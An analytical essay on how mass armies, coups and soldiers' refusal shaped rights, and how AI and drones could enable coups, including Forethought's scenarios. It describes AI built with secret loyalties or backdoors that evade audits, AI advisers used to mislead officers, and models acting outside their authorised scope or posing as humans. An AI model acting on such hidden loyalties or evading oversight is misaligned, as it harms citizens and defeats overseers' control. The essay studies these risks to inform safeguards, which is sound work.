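In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski used the term "military participation ratio" for the share of a population that a state uses in war. He argued that societies with a higher ratio tend to be more equal, because rulers who need most people's help have to treat them better. He based this on the view that armies shape society mainly by distributing "the ability to use violence", as quoted in Liberty and Power's summary of the book, *Stanislav Andreski* (2005).

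Andreski also thought that growing armed forces make a society more hierarchical, and that organised armies had a growing advantage over unarmed civilians. He therefore didn't claim that large armies make people free. A state could conscript millions of people and still repress them.

*Forged Through Fire*, by the political scientists John Ferejohn and Frances McCall Rosenbluth, applies a similar argument to history from ancient Athens onwards. According to NYU Law's *A Fighting Chance for Democracy*, they argue that medieval aristocrats could keep power to themselves because heavy cavalry didn't require masses of peasants, but that elites later had to concede some rights to raise the large infantry that gunpowder weapons required.

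The size of armies depended on transport as well as weapons. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) collected data on thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*. Before railways, armies mostly lived off the land they marched through, so an army of millions would soon have starved. Railways could supply such an army with food and the telegraph could carry its orders, which let states field 10% or more of their population.

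The researchers found that armies grew substantially after 1859, when France first made major military use of railways, but found no significant increase after 1789, when the French Revolution began. Armies shrank after 1970, when cruise missiles were becoming practical. Countries with more kilometres of railway also mobilised more of their people, and countries with cruise missiles mobilised fewer. Once the researchers accounted for railways and cruise missiles, the dates no longer had a significant effect.

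States might have built more railways because they already wanted large armies, in which case the railways would not have caused armies to grow. Onorato and colleagues answer that governments expecting war usually took over railways or changed their routes, but seldom built more track. They have no similar answer for cruise missiles, so the evidence that precision weapons ended the mass army is weaker.

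Their study explains how large armies were, but it doesn't explain who got the vote. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a literature review on automation and democracy, cites research showing that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Britain's 1918 reform let men who had served in the war vote at 19, while other men had to wait until 21. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, during the Vietnam War, after campaigners argued that anyone old enough to be drafted was old enough to vote.

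But rulers could also persuade people to fight without giving them power. A paper by Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), argues that elites provided public services and took less for themselves, but also tried to make the population more homogeneous. Village schools could do both, teaching future conscripts to read and to see dying for the king as an honour.

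Military service didn't earn everyone the same reward either. The sociologist Yagil Levy calls a group's ability to turn military service into rights and other benefits in civilian life "convertibility". Black Americans fought for the Union in the Civil War and in both world wars, but most Black Southerners could not vote until the 1960s.

### The end of the "Age of the Gun"

The economics writer Noah Smith applied this history to drones in *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power* (2014), a blog post that Quartz also published as *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*. Smith begins with the gun, which let a farmer with two weeks' training kill a nobleman who had trained all his life. Military success then depended on motivating large numbers of ordinary people. Tanks and bombers did not end this, because they cost so much that cheap infantry could still wear down a rich country in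 a long war.

Smith expects the change to come when autonomous drones become cheaper than infantry at any scale. A small group could then do as it liked regardless of public opinion, and its rule would last because it would not need to win anyone over. Most people might also lose their jobs to automation. Smith doubts that the rich would accept the usual answer, which is to tax them and pay everyone else, once they no longer needed or feared the poor.

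Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous weapons and incentives for oppression* (2016) makes a similar argument about a ruler's inner circle. Dictators usually buy the loyalty of generals, officials and businessmen with money and privileges. If autonomous weapons could track and threaten these people, a dictator might frighten them into support instead. The post acknowledges the objection that leaders also need large bureaucracies, which weapons can't replace.

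Smith distinguished autonomous drones from the remote-controlled drones of 2014 and allowed a couple of decades for his prediction to come true. Twelve years later, drone forces still need many people, and the cost comparison has to include them. Ukraine's figures suggested roughly three to ten people for each drone launched per day.

Smith's claim that guns protected ordinary people is also doubtful. Von Knebel reports little correlation between heavily armed populations and democracy. Libya had 15.5 guns for every 100 people in 2007, yet the rebels of 2011 needed NATO air support to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. Guns can make repression harder even when they aren't enough to defeat a government, but that is weaker protection than Smith describes.

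### Dictators with mass armies, democracies with small ones

Many dictatorships have built mass armies, which they should have avoided if needing soldiers forced rulers to share power. Reason's *Marxists* (1985) compared countries by the number of full-time soldiers per 1,000 people and found that Marxist states had more than other countries. North Korea has about 1.2 million soldiers in a population of about 26 million, one of the highest ratios in the world, yet its people have gained almost no political rights.

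Smith accepts that mass movements helped create the tyrannies of Stalin and Mao, but argues that these rulers still had to win people's support and that their regimes softened when people stopped believing in them. That softening took decades in the Soviet Union, and it hasn't happened in North Korea after more than seventy years. Rulers can evidently use fear, propaganda and informers to get millions of people to serve while giving them little in return.

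Democracies with small armies are also a problem for the theory. Britain's last conscripts went home in 1963 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, but neither country took the vote away from people it no longer needed as soldiers. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has been a democracy ever since. Onorato and colleagues argue that mass armies became less useful from about 1970. Dozens of countries in southern Europe, Latin America, Asia and eastern Europe became democratic between then and 2000, when the theory would predict a retreat from democracy.

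*The "new" military and income inequality* tested a related idea with data on 82 countries from 1970 to 2000. Countries that spent more per soldier became more unequal, which the study attributes to armies buying advanced weapons instead of employing unskilled people. The share of the population in the armed forces had no significant effect on inequality. That counts against Andreski's ratio, at least for income inequality in the late twentieth century, though few of these countries fought a mass war in that period.

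Rulers' need for soldiers may help explain why people gained rights, but it doesn't explain why they keep them. Courts, parties and habits can outlast the conditions that created them. States also still need workers and taxpayers, which gives citizens influence. Kulveit and colleagues mention South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments invested in education and democracy followed about two generations later. Citizens would keep this influence even if drones replaced soldiers, unless AI also replaced most workers. Ferejohn worries that democracy will gradually atrophy if governments ask citizens only to vote and consume, and fifty years may be too short to rule that out.

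Small Wars Journal (2026) says that uncrewed swarms "completely snap" the link between armies and citizenship, but precision weapons and professional armies had already weakened it. Even after those changes, governments still depended on a small number of soldiers who could refuse orders. A cruise missile can destroy a bunker abroad, but governments needed people to hold a television station or keep a crowd out of a ministry.

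Kulveit and colleagues warn that automated forces would weaken soldiers' power to refuse orders. They add that revolution has been the population's last resort, and that a government with such forces would have less reason to fear one. How much protection the population would lose depends on how reliably soldiers have used that power.

### Why officers join the side they expect to win

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that officers in a coup mostly try to join the side they think other officers will join, because being on the losing side is dangerous and a divided army could start a civil war. He rejects the views that coups are battles won by the stronger force or a kind of election in which officers support the side they prefer. He studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants, many of them in Ghana.

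A simple calculation, which isn't Singh's, shows why preferences might matter so little. Suppose an officer thinks the coup will succeed with probability *p*, and he would suffer a loss *L* if he ended up on the losing side. His own choice is unlikely to decide the outcome. His expected loss is *pL* if he stays loyal and (1 − *p*)*L* if he joins. So he does better by joining whenever *p* is above 50%, even if he dislikes the plotters.

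That is why plotters rush to seize radio and television stations. Singh thinks they should spend little time on air justifying themselves and instead announce that they have already won, because the coup will succeed if officers believe it already has. *Seizing Power*, Sutton's (2016) review of Singh's book, describes this tactic as "making a fact". Generals are better at it than captains because their claims to have the army's support are more believable.

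The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 shows the same process working against the plotters. The plotters included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, and had far more troops than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who opposed them. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, recounts Singh's explanation that Yeltsin's supporters spread word that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops wouldn't obey, and called off the attack on the parliament building at the last moment.

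Orbach, a historian of military revolts, thinks Singh underestimates how much belief matters. When German officers tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944, both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow the plotters while he was alive, so the coup collapsed once it was clear that he had survived. In Japan in 1936, rebel officers held much of central Tokyo, with sympathy from some generals, until the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. The calculation can include belief as an extra loss, *d*, that the officer suffers if he joins a coup he thinks is wrong. He then joins only when *p* exceeds ½ + *d*/(2*L*). If *d* is 40% of *L*, he must think the coup is more than 70% likely to succeed, and if *d* is larger than *L*, he never joins.

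Other evidence suggests that Singh's theory is incomplete. Turkish plotters captured the state broadcaster in 2016, but President Erdoğan spoke to the country through a phone and crowds surrounded the plotters' tanks. Beth Rabinowitz points out in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* that a 1967 coup in Ghana failed when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters, even though the plotters controlled the broadcasts. Sutton adds that senior officers may succeed more often because they command more troops. Still, Singh's main point is well supported, which is that plotters need other soldiers' cooperation and their chance of getting it can change within hours.

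### Armies that fired and armies that didn't

Soldiers have sometimes saved lives by refusing orders, but refusal has often failed. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Group Army against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities removed him, and a military court sent him to prison. Other officers led his troops into the city, where the army killed hundreds of people and perhaps many more.

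The same army can treat protesters differently within a few years. Egypt's army largely avoided firing on the crowds in Cairo's Tahrir Square in early 2011, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned. In August 2013, after the army had overthrown Mubarak's elected successor, Egyptian security forces cleared a protest camp in Rabaa Square and killed at least 817 people, according to Human Rights Watch. The army's restraint in 2011 probably owed as much to self-interest as to conscience, because the generals could sacrifice Mubarak and keep their own power. In 2013, the protesters were demanding the return of the president the generals had just removed.

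South Korea's army has also fired on civilians. In May 1980, after General Chun Doo-hwan extended martial law across the country, paratroopers in Gwangju beat and shot protesters and bystanders. More than 160 civilians were killed, according to official counts. South Korean courts convicted Chun of insurrection in the 1990s, so the officers ordered to enter parliament in 2024 knew they could be convicted if they obeyed.

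### Six hours of martial law in Seoul

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at about 10:27 p.m. on 3 December 2024. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralysing the government. A decree issued soon afterwards banned all political activity, including the Assembly's work. But the constitution requires the president to end martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demand it, so to keep it in force Yoon had to prevent 151 members from voting to end it.

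Police blocked the gates, and some lawmakers climbed over the fence. Special forces were coming by helicopter, but an officer at the Capital Defence Command later testified that he had repeatedly withheld clearance because nobody would tell him the purpose of the flight. This delayed the troops by about forty minutes. When they arrived, they broke windows to get in, while parliamentary staff piled up furniture and sprayed fire extinguishers at them. The soldiers had the weapons to force their way through but didn't use them.

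At about 1 a.m., all 190 lawmakers in the chamber voted to end martial law. The soldiers began to withdraw, and Yoon agreed to lift martial law at about 4:30.

The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, testified that Yoon had phoned and told him to break down the doors and drag people out before there were enough of them to vote. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defence Command testified that his superior gave him a similar order. Cho didn't carry it out, and he told reinforcements to wait before crossing a bridge leading to the Assembly. Yoon denied ordering anyone to remove lawmakers and said he had sent the troops to keep order.

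The Constitutional Court rejected this account when it removed Yoon from office by eight votes to none on 4 April 2025. It found that he had sent troops to obstruct the Assembly and that no emergency justified martial law. It also credited the Assembly's quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively. In February 2026, the Seoul Central District Court found Yoon guilty of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison. It sentenced his former defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, to thirty years. Yoon appealed.

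Singh's theory explains much of that night. Yoon had a president's legal authority and the help of several senior generals, but he didn't convince the officers below them that he had already won. As in Moscow in 1991, the plan failed mainly because soldiers held back, and few had to rebel openly. Civilians mattered more than Singh would predict, since they delayed the troops and made it obvious that clearing the building would mean hurting people on live television.

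The lawmakers needed only about two and a half hours to assemble and vote, so even a forty-minute delay helped them. An autonomous aircraft would have proceeded without an explanation of its mission. But no drone in service can pull a lawmaker out of a chamber alive, so with drones alone Yoon could only have threatened or killed the lawmakers. That order would have been much harder to give, and to justify afterwards, than an order to arrest them.

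### How much of an army would a ruler have to automate?

The following calculation is the author's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that machines make up a share *a* of a country's force and always obey the ruler, and that a share *c* of the human units also obey. The ruler can then use

*a* + (1 − *a*)*c*

of the whole force. If he needs a share *t*, he has to automate at least (*t* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). With 30% of human units obeying and 60% of the force needed, that is 0.3/0.7, or about 43%. If half the human units obey, the ruler needs to automate only 20%, and if a tenth do, he needs 56%.

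The 60% figure is cautious, because it would give the ruler a three-to-two advantage even if every unit that refused also fought him. In a coup, most units wait to see what happens. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that a loyal tenth of the force could be enough if the rest do nothing. A country could therefore be in danger long before machines made up 43% of its army.

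The calculation also assumes that the machines work without people. Suppose instead that only a share *m* of them have crews willing to arm, charge and repair them. The usable force is then *am* + (1 − *a*)*c*. If 80% of the crews cooperate, the ruler has to automate 60% of the force to reach the same target. If crews refuse as often as other soldiers do, so that *m* is also 30%, the ruler can use only 30% of the force however much of it he automates.

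Crews would have more influence over a long campaign of repression than over a one-night coup. Drones charged and armed the day before a coup can fly that night without anyone's help, but a campaign that lasts months requires repairs and replacement drones. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) cites a 2023 estimate that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, though a government facing unarmed citizens would lose far fewer. Even so, a ruler could pay and vet a few hundred technicians much more easily than a hundred thousand soldiers.

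Units aren't interchangeable either, which can help or hurt the ruler. If he needs people to detain lawmakers, extra drones won't make up for infantry who refuse. But he can choose which units to ask. If ten units could each do the job, and each has an independent 30% chance of obeying, the chance that at least one obeys is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. Xu's refusal did not protect the protesters in Beijing because the government could turn to other units. In practice, units don't decide independently, and refusal works best when it spreads. A machine force is just as varied. Davidson expects an automated military to consist of hundreds of different AI systems in complicated combinations, not robots that replace soldiers one for one, so controlling all of them could be difficult.

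Human opponents can also fight back, for example by jamming the drones or capturing the control stations. Officers who refuse to obey may know exactly where these are. The machines could also affect whether soldiers obey. If officers see a large force that is certain to obey, they may conclude that the ruler will win. Suppose the share of human units that obey starts at 30% and rises by half a percentage point for each point of automation. The ruler then has to automate only 28% of the force. If obedience instead falls at the same rate, because soldiers are disgusted at machines being turned on their neighbours, he has to automate 60%, and by then no human unit obeys him.

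All these figures depend on invented inputs, and nobody has measured how soldiers would respond to an automated force on their own streets. Even so, a ruler's gain from machines depends heavily on who maintains them and what the remaining soldiers expect, so counting an army's robots isn't enough to tell whether the government still needs its soldiers' consent.

### Machines that refuse

Engineers could build the machines to refuse unlawful orders instead of always obeying the ruler. A machine that refused reliably might be a better safeguard than a soldier. Soldiers fear punishment, want promotion, copy one another and sometimes hate the people they face. The troops in Gwangju and Rabaa Square could have refused but killed people anyway. A machine has no career to protect and no reason to join the side it expects to win. If every drone in a fleet ran the same software, all of them would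 refuse the same order, so none would risk refusing alone.

In the illustration, this would reverse the effect of automation. If machines made up 43% of the force and refused an unlawful order, and only 30% of the human units obeyed it, the ruler could use 17% of the force, compared with 30% if the force were entirely human.

Someone has to decide which orders the machines will refuse and stop the ruler from changing those rules. Davidson notes that, under current US law, it might be completely legal to programme military robots to follow the president's instructions. American soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution, but an automated force would have this loyalty only if someone built it in. Uniformity would make the machines' refusal reliable, but it would also mean that a single software change could alter the whole force, whereas a ruler who wants to change the minds of 100,000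 soldiers has to persuade or frighten them separately.

Legality can also be hard to judge in time. South Korea's constitution allows the president to declare martial law, and the Constitutional Court took four months to rule on Yoon's declaration. A machine with a general rule against unlawful orders would have to judge legality within minutes, possibly from false information. It could instead follow a narrower rule, such as never entering parliament without parliament's consent. A machine that refused too readily might also fail to defend parliament against real attackers.

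A machine that correctly refused to join a coup might still do nothing to stop one. Davidson's loyal tenth wins because everyone else stays passive, and law-abiding drones that stayed in their hangars would be as passive as frightened soldiers. To prevent the coup, someone other than the ruler would need the authority to deploy them.

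## How could a small group use AI to seize power?

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the most detailed account of how someone might exploit a force of obedient machines. They argue that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy.

"AI-Enabled Coups", a paper published in April 2025, bases its argument on AI that doesn't exist yet. It assumes systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion, hacking and public administration, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. According to the paper, many researchers and industry leaders considered this plausible within five or ten years, though others disagreed.

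Forethought calculates that one AI project could also run one to ten billion copies of such AI if, by 2030, the AI can match a person's work using no more computing than a human brain. A copy that never stops works 8,760 hours a year, about five times as many as a full-time employee, so together the copies would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. If the AI needed a hundred times as much computing as a brain, the same machines would do the work of 50 to 500 million people, still far more than any general staff employs.

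### AI workers loyal to one leader

If AI does an institution's work, few employees are left to refuse or report an order, and whoever writes the AI's instructions might make all the AI systems obey one person. Heads of state, senior officers and the chief executives of AI companies are best placed to do this because they already have the authority to give orders.

A leader could gain control of robots that obey his illegal orders, even if he never planned a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army rushes to buy combat robots because a rival country is threatening war. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority, so the robots later carry out some of his illegal orders.

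This can only happen if AI already does much of the institution's work and courts, legislators and officials have failed to insist on better rules. They are more likely to fail during a war or other emergency, when there is less time for scrutiny. But the leader has to make his demands more or less openly, so opponents have a chance to stop him before the machines are in service.

### Secret loyalties

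A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or group against the system's stated purpose. Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI company is the most likely person to plant one, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign government might also try.

An executive at an AI company could first replace its researchers with AI that openly obeys him. He could then have that AI build a new generation with a hidden loyalty to him, and each generation could pass the loyalty on to the next. Eventually some of these systems might design or control weapons. An army inspecting the weapons would have to detect a loyalty that had been built into the company's software years earlier.

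This requires AI to do nearly all the company's research with little human review. The loyalty also has to carry over to every new generation of AI and go undetected in every test, and an army has to buy the resulting AI.

Researchers can already plant hidden behaviour in language models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave differently when a trigger appeared, and standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that auditors who see only a model's answers can miss a secret loyalty confined to narrow circumstances.

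Auditors seem to be better at finding a model's hidden aims when they have more access to it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden aim. Three teams could study its internal workings and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only question the model, and failed. The aim was to exploit flaws in the model's training, not to serve a person, so this is indirect evidence about whether auditors could detect secret loyalties. A company determined to hide such a loyalty could also train its model to pass the tests it expected auditors to use.

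Davidson said on the podcast AXRP that it would be very hard to get away with a well-hidden loyalty today, because AI systems are still unreliable and behave haphazardly. Somebody might also keep a copy of the model and discover the loyalty years later with a new test. Suppose, for illustration, that each year's new tests have a 10% chance of finding it. The chance that it stays hidden for five years is then 0.9⁵, or about 59%. An executive would run this risk the whole time he waited for an army to buy and deploy his systems.

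### The best AI in a few hands

A small group could also gain an advantage by having much better AI than everyone else. Forethought expects the number of leading AI projects to shrink. Its report cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027, which few organisations can afford. A company whose AI can do AI research might pull further ahead of its rivals, and a government might merge the leading projects into one for security reasons.

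Access to the best models could also narrow within a company. If AI replaces the researchers, fewer people need to use those models, and executives might demand unmonitored access for themselves. Senior officials could demand it too, citing national security. Exclusive access is most dangerous if the group is far ahead of everyone else and outsiders don't know how good its systems are.

Companies already have good reasons to restrict some models. In 2026 Anthropic initially withheld Claude Mythos from the public because of its hacking ability, and let selected companies use it to find and repair weaknesses in their software. This selective access makes it harder for criminals to attack those companies, but lets one private company decide who gets help defending themselves first.

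Davidson is unsure whether exclusive access would be enough for a coup without loyal machines. He told AXRP that a leader would most obviously use that access to obtain loyal machines, for example by asking for political advice on how to get his preferred software into the army. Loyal machines could be enough without a brilliant adviser, because the strategy would be obvious once the army obeyed one person.

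### Seizing power with the army

Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Coups rarely happen in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect one another to be. Drones matter most in coups because replacing soldiers with drones also removes those expectations.

A president or general might control the drones through a badly designed chain of command, and a developer might control them through a secret loyalty built into their AI. A group with far better hacking skills than the army's defenders might take over some drones and disable others. Hacking is a greater danger if one company's AI has designed most of the army's systems, since many of them may then share the same weaknesses.

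AI planning could help plotters even if the army has no autonomous weapons. During a coup, officers tend to join whichever side they expect to win. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and the plotters use it to tell all of them at once that the coup already has the army's support. An officer could phone a colleague to check, but the colleague may have just read the same message. This works only if officers already trust the adviser enough to act on its advice in a crisis.

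### Removing checks from inside the government

An elected leader can take over more gradually by filling the courts and legislature with loyalists and changing the law. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020.

Early in this route, a leader with much better AI than the opposition could use it to plan how to win elections and form alliances, and to find legal loopholes. Cheap AI labour would also let the government enforce laws it had lacked the staff to enforce, and the leader could direct this enforcement at opponents. If AI replaced civil servants, fewer people inside the government could refuse or expose the leader's orders. Forethought adds that taxes on AI companies could make a government less dependent on its citizens, much as oil revenue does.

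The leader would need drones mainly at the end, if protesters filled the streets and soldiers refused to remove them. Davidson expects him to use as little force as possible even then, because he benefits if people still consider him the legitimate president. The drones might only have to clear a square, and once people knew he could do that, he could ignore court rulings more safely.

A leader who already has legal authority starts from the easiest position, because he can defend each step in public as a normal use of that authority. An executive who secretly made an AI system loyal to himself could lose everything if someone found out.

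### Building a private army

Davidson told AXRP that he knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to seize power. He gives two reasons: the weapons need soldiers, whom the state trains, and several manufacturers would have to conspire. But autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a single company might come to dominate military AI. The nearest recent case is probably that of Yevgeny Prigozhin, whose mercenaries marched towards Moscow in 2023 before he called them off.

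In Forethought's scenario, a company automates its research and then replaces its own employees. It earns trillions of dollars and sets up factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to build a drone army. A president or general could try something similar by diverting military purchases to a personal guard.

Automation would make such a plan easier to keep secret because fewer people would need to be involved. If we assume, for illustration, that each person has an independent 5% chance of informing, the chance that nobody does is 0.95ⁿ for *n* people, which is 8% for fifty people and 77% for five.

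Keeping quiet would not hide the factories, though, and a government could inspect them or cut off their power. The danger is greatest if the factories openly make ordinary robots and can switch to making weapons within days. Drones are essential to this route, while strategic planning would mostly help the company conceal its aims and decide when to act. This is the most demanding route because the company would need a huge lead in AI, robotics and manufacturing at the same time.

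Forethought's scenarios suggest some signs to look for before any of these attempts:

| Route | What must already be true | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Military takeover | The army relies on autonomous weapons or on one AI adviser | One person can command many weapons alone, or most systems come from one supplier |
| Removal of checks by an elected leader | AI does much of the government's work, and opponents lack equally good AI | The leader demands software that obeys him personally, or introduces it under emergency powers |
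| Private force | One organisation is far ahead in AI, robots and factories | Executives use the best models without monitoring, or their factories could quickly switch to weapons |

### Amodei's drone army and whom he fears

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* treats a drone army and an AI strategist as parts of the same danger. The strategist could work out how its owner should combine drones with surveillance and propaganda, and might devise methods no person has thought of.

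In March 2026 Amodei warned that one leader might control ten million drones, according to Business Today's *'Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army'* (2026). Ukraine seems to need three to ten people for each drone it launches per day, so flying all ten million in one day would take 30 to 100 million people. Amodei's scenario therefore requires machines that carry, arm and repair the drones as well as fly them.

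Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because China combines strong AI with an autocratic government and high-tech surveillance. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second, because their safeguards against turning the army or intelligence services on their own citizens may fail if these forces need very few people. He ranks undemocratic countries with large data centres third and AI companies fourth. Companies have the computers and the expertise, but they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would have to build would be illegal or at least very suspicious.

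Forethought instead ranks the leaders of AI projects as among the biggest risks, alongside heads of state and military officials. The rankings differ partly because Amodei's also covers foreign conquest and repression by governments already in power. Davidson agrees with him that China and Russia are at very high risk, since their leaders have already removed most of the checks that a coup would have to overcome. But Amodei's argument about companies is less reassuring if they can place their AI inside the state, because they could then use the state's infrastructure without building their own.

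Amodei admits that it is awkward for the head of an AI company to rank these threats. The Decoder notes that Palantir, one of the partners that supply Claude to the government, also works for US immigration authorities. The Decoder finds no basic contradiction between this arrangement and the limits Amodei proposes, but warns that Anthropic's products could strengthen autocracy in the United States.

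Amodei would ban democracies from using AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home. He thinks drone armies also have legitimate uses, so he suggests closer oversight of them, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive.

### Would the machines obey?

Plotters could use a drone army only if it followed their orders, and one that pursued its own aims could endanger them. In 2026, AI laboratories reported that some of their models had acted outside their authorised scope. A cautious general might conclude that such systems are too unreliable for a coup, because one early mistake could expose everyone involved.

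Davidson replies that unreliable AI protects a country only if the plotters know it is unreliable. A president who wrongly believed that his drones were loyal could still use them to take power, though he might later lose it to the machines. Models that overstep their instructions also won't necessarily refuse illegal orders. A system willing to break rules to complete a task could be useful to a plotter, at least during the coup itself.

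Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, argued that self-interest could deter an executive from using a secretly loyal AI to stage a coup. An executive who succeeds in giving an AI a secret loyalty has shown that AI can hide its aims, so he should worry that it is hiding some from him. If he thinks there is a one in twenty chance of this, he might decide against a coup, because he already has a comfortable life and could end up handing the country to an AI that doesn't serve him.

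Davidson doubted that this would stop him. A company that has decided to release a model has already accepted some risk that it has hidden aims, whether 5% or 0.5%, and Davidson saw no obvious reason a secret loyalty would make that risk much larger. He also expected secret loyalties to become possible before AI can hide aims of its own, because a large research effort can prepare a model for known tests, while a model acting alone would have to work out how to pass them.

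Filan answered that a coup requires the executive to spread his AI through the army faster than he otherwise would, which increases the damage if he is wrong about being able to control it. Davidson agreed that this was a good point. Fear of losing control of the AI should therefore deter some executives, but mainly those who already take that danger seriously.

### Would other AI systems stop a coup?

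Parliaments, courts and rival companies could also use AI, perhaps to spot a plot early or find flaws in the army's software. This is a strong objection as long as several companies have systems of similar quality. Forethought itself says different companies' systems could monitor one another, and Davidson concedes that a small group would struggle to take over if everyone had equally good AI.

A rival AI outside the government can give good advice, but this doesn't give anyone control of a robot. Davidson notes that only the government can install software on its military robots, and that an outsider's AI has no legal power to issue official decisions. Rival AI would therefore be most useful before the army deploys its robots, when there is still time to reject a bad command structure.

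In *On the Adolescence of Technology*, his critique of Amodei's essay, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that AI systems would keep one another in balance. People have to cooperate because each of them can be in only one place and do a limited amount of work. He argues that AI systems lack these limits and that many of them will be copies of the same model, able to coordinate almost perfectly. He is writing about AI taking power for itself, but his point about copies also applies to coups. Ten government departments that all used one company's model would provide no protection against a coup if that model had a secret loyalty.

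### Would the new rulers still need everyone else?

Seizing a capital is easier than running a country afterwards. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back because so many parts of society were dissatisfied. Soldiers can force people to stay at home much more easily than they can force people to run hospitals, banks and ports well.

Davidson argues that sufficiently powerful AI could replace people who refuse to cooperate. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could reduce this to less than $1. Strikes would then have much less effect, and a ruler could eventually replace even his allies.

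A few battalions' worth of loyal machines might be enough to take power, but replacing a population that refused to cooperate would require automating most of the economy. Until that happened, strikes could still hurt the new government, and other countries could refuse to sell it chips or machine parts. These obstacles would least hinder an elected leader who kept the support of much of the public, since many people would willingly keep working for him.

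### Could automation come too slowly?

Armies take years to buy and test equipment, and the Replicator programme showed how badly a rushed purchase can go. If military automation takes decades, legislators have time to notice a dangerous command structure and change it.

AI may also be slower to master strategy than other skills. Davidson told AXRP that he expects strategic planning to come later than coding or mathematics. Developers have much less to train on, because nobody can quickly tell whether a political plan was good, whereas a computer can check a proof at once. Davidson was surprised, though, by studies in which AI was about as persuasive as the best humans. He was recalling them from memory, and the University of Zurich researchers behind one of them were not expected to publish it because their AI had posed as people on a forum that forbids this.

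Forethought replies that war or fear of a rival could push armies to deploy systems before they are ready, and that plotters don't need a fully automated army. Slow military automation would also do little against a leader who uses AI in ministries and election campaigns. Delay does protect against the other routes, but only if governments use the time.

### How likely is it?

Forethought calls the risk of an AI-enabled coup "alarmingly high" in its main text, without giving a number, and says that good safeguards could make it very low. It bases this judgement on scenarios rather than data. Past coups are a poor guide because none of the plotters could replace their soldiers with machines. More than 200 coups succeeded worldwide in about sixty years, or over three a year, but most were in countries that were not stable democracies.

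On AXRP, Davidson called AI-enabled coups the second most important AI risk, after AI taking over by itself. He thinks additional work on coups would do more good, because fewer people study them. He considers coups more worrying than AI-assisted terrorism, partly because many people want power while very few want to kill everyone, though he said he hadn't examined that comparison in depth.

The number of steps also affects the odds. Suppose a company has to gain a large lead, hide its intentions, get its systems into the army and then control them, and each step has a 50% chance of success if the earlier ones succeeded. Its overall chance is about 6%. If a president needs only two such steps, his chance is 25%. These percentages are invented, and Davidson sees arguments both ways on whether a president or a company is more likely to succeed. But a president needs less secrecy and already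 commands the army, so he is probably the greater danger unless one company gets very far ahead.

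## Can drones and simulated populations help governments control their citizens?

A government already in power can use drones against people in its own country. Haiti's government has used them since March 2025 against the gangs that control much of the capital, Port-au-Prince. According to Human Rights Watch's *Haiti* (2026), drone strikes killed at least 1,243 people in 141 operations up to 21 January 2026. The dead included 17 children and at least 43 adults who reportedly were not gang members.

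### Armed drones over Port-au-Prince

The weapons are quadcopters carrying explosives. Operators steer them by live video and control the attack, and Human Rights Watch describes no role for AI in choosing targets. The operators belong to a task force that Haitian Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé set up in 2025. IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months* reports that the task force works outside the normal oversight of the national police and that the American security company Vectus Global sent nearly 200 people to support it.

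The government could therefore attack gang districts without sending in its own police officers, but it came to depend on a foreign company that needs a US licence to export its services.

On 20 September 2025 a drone exploded near a sports complex in Haiti where children had gathered to collect presents from a gang. It killed nine children aged 3 to 12 and one other person who was not in the gang. In UNOG Newsroom's *UN Human Rights report on impact of the expanding reach of gangs*, a spokesperson for the UN human rights office said that some or even most of the drone and helicopter attacks in the country could be described as targeted killings. In March 2026 the office found no sign that Haitian prosecutors had begun investigating whether the attacks were legal.

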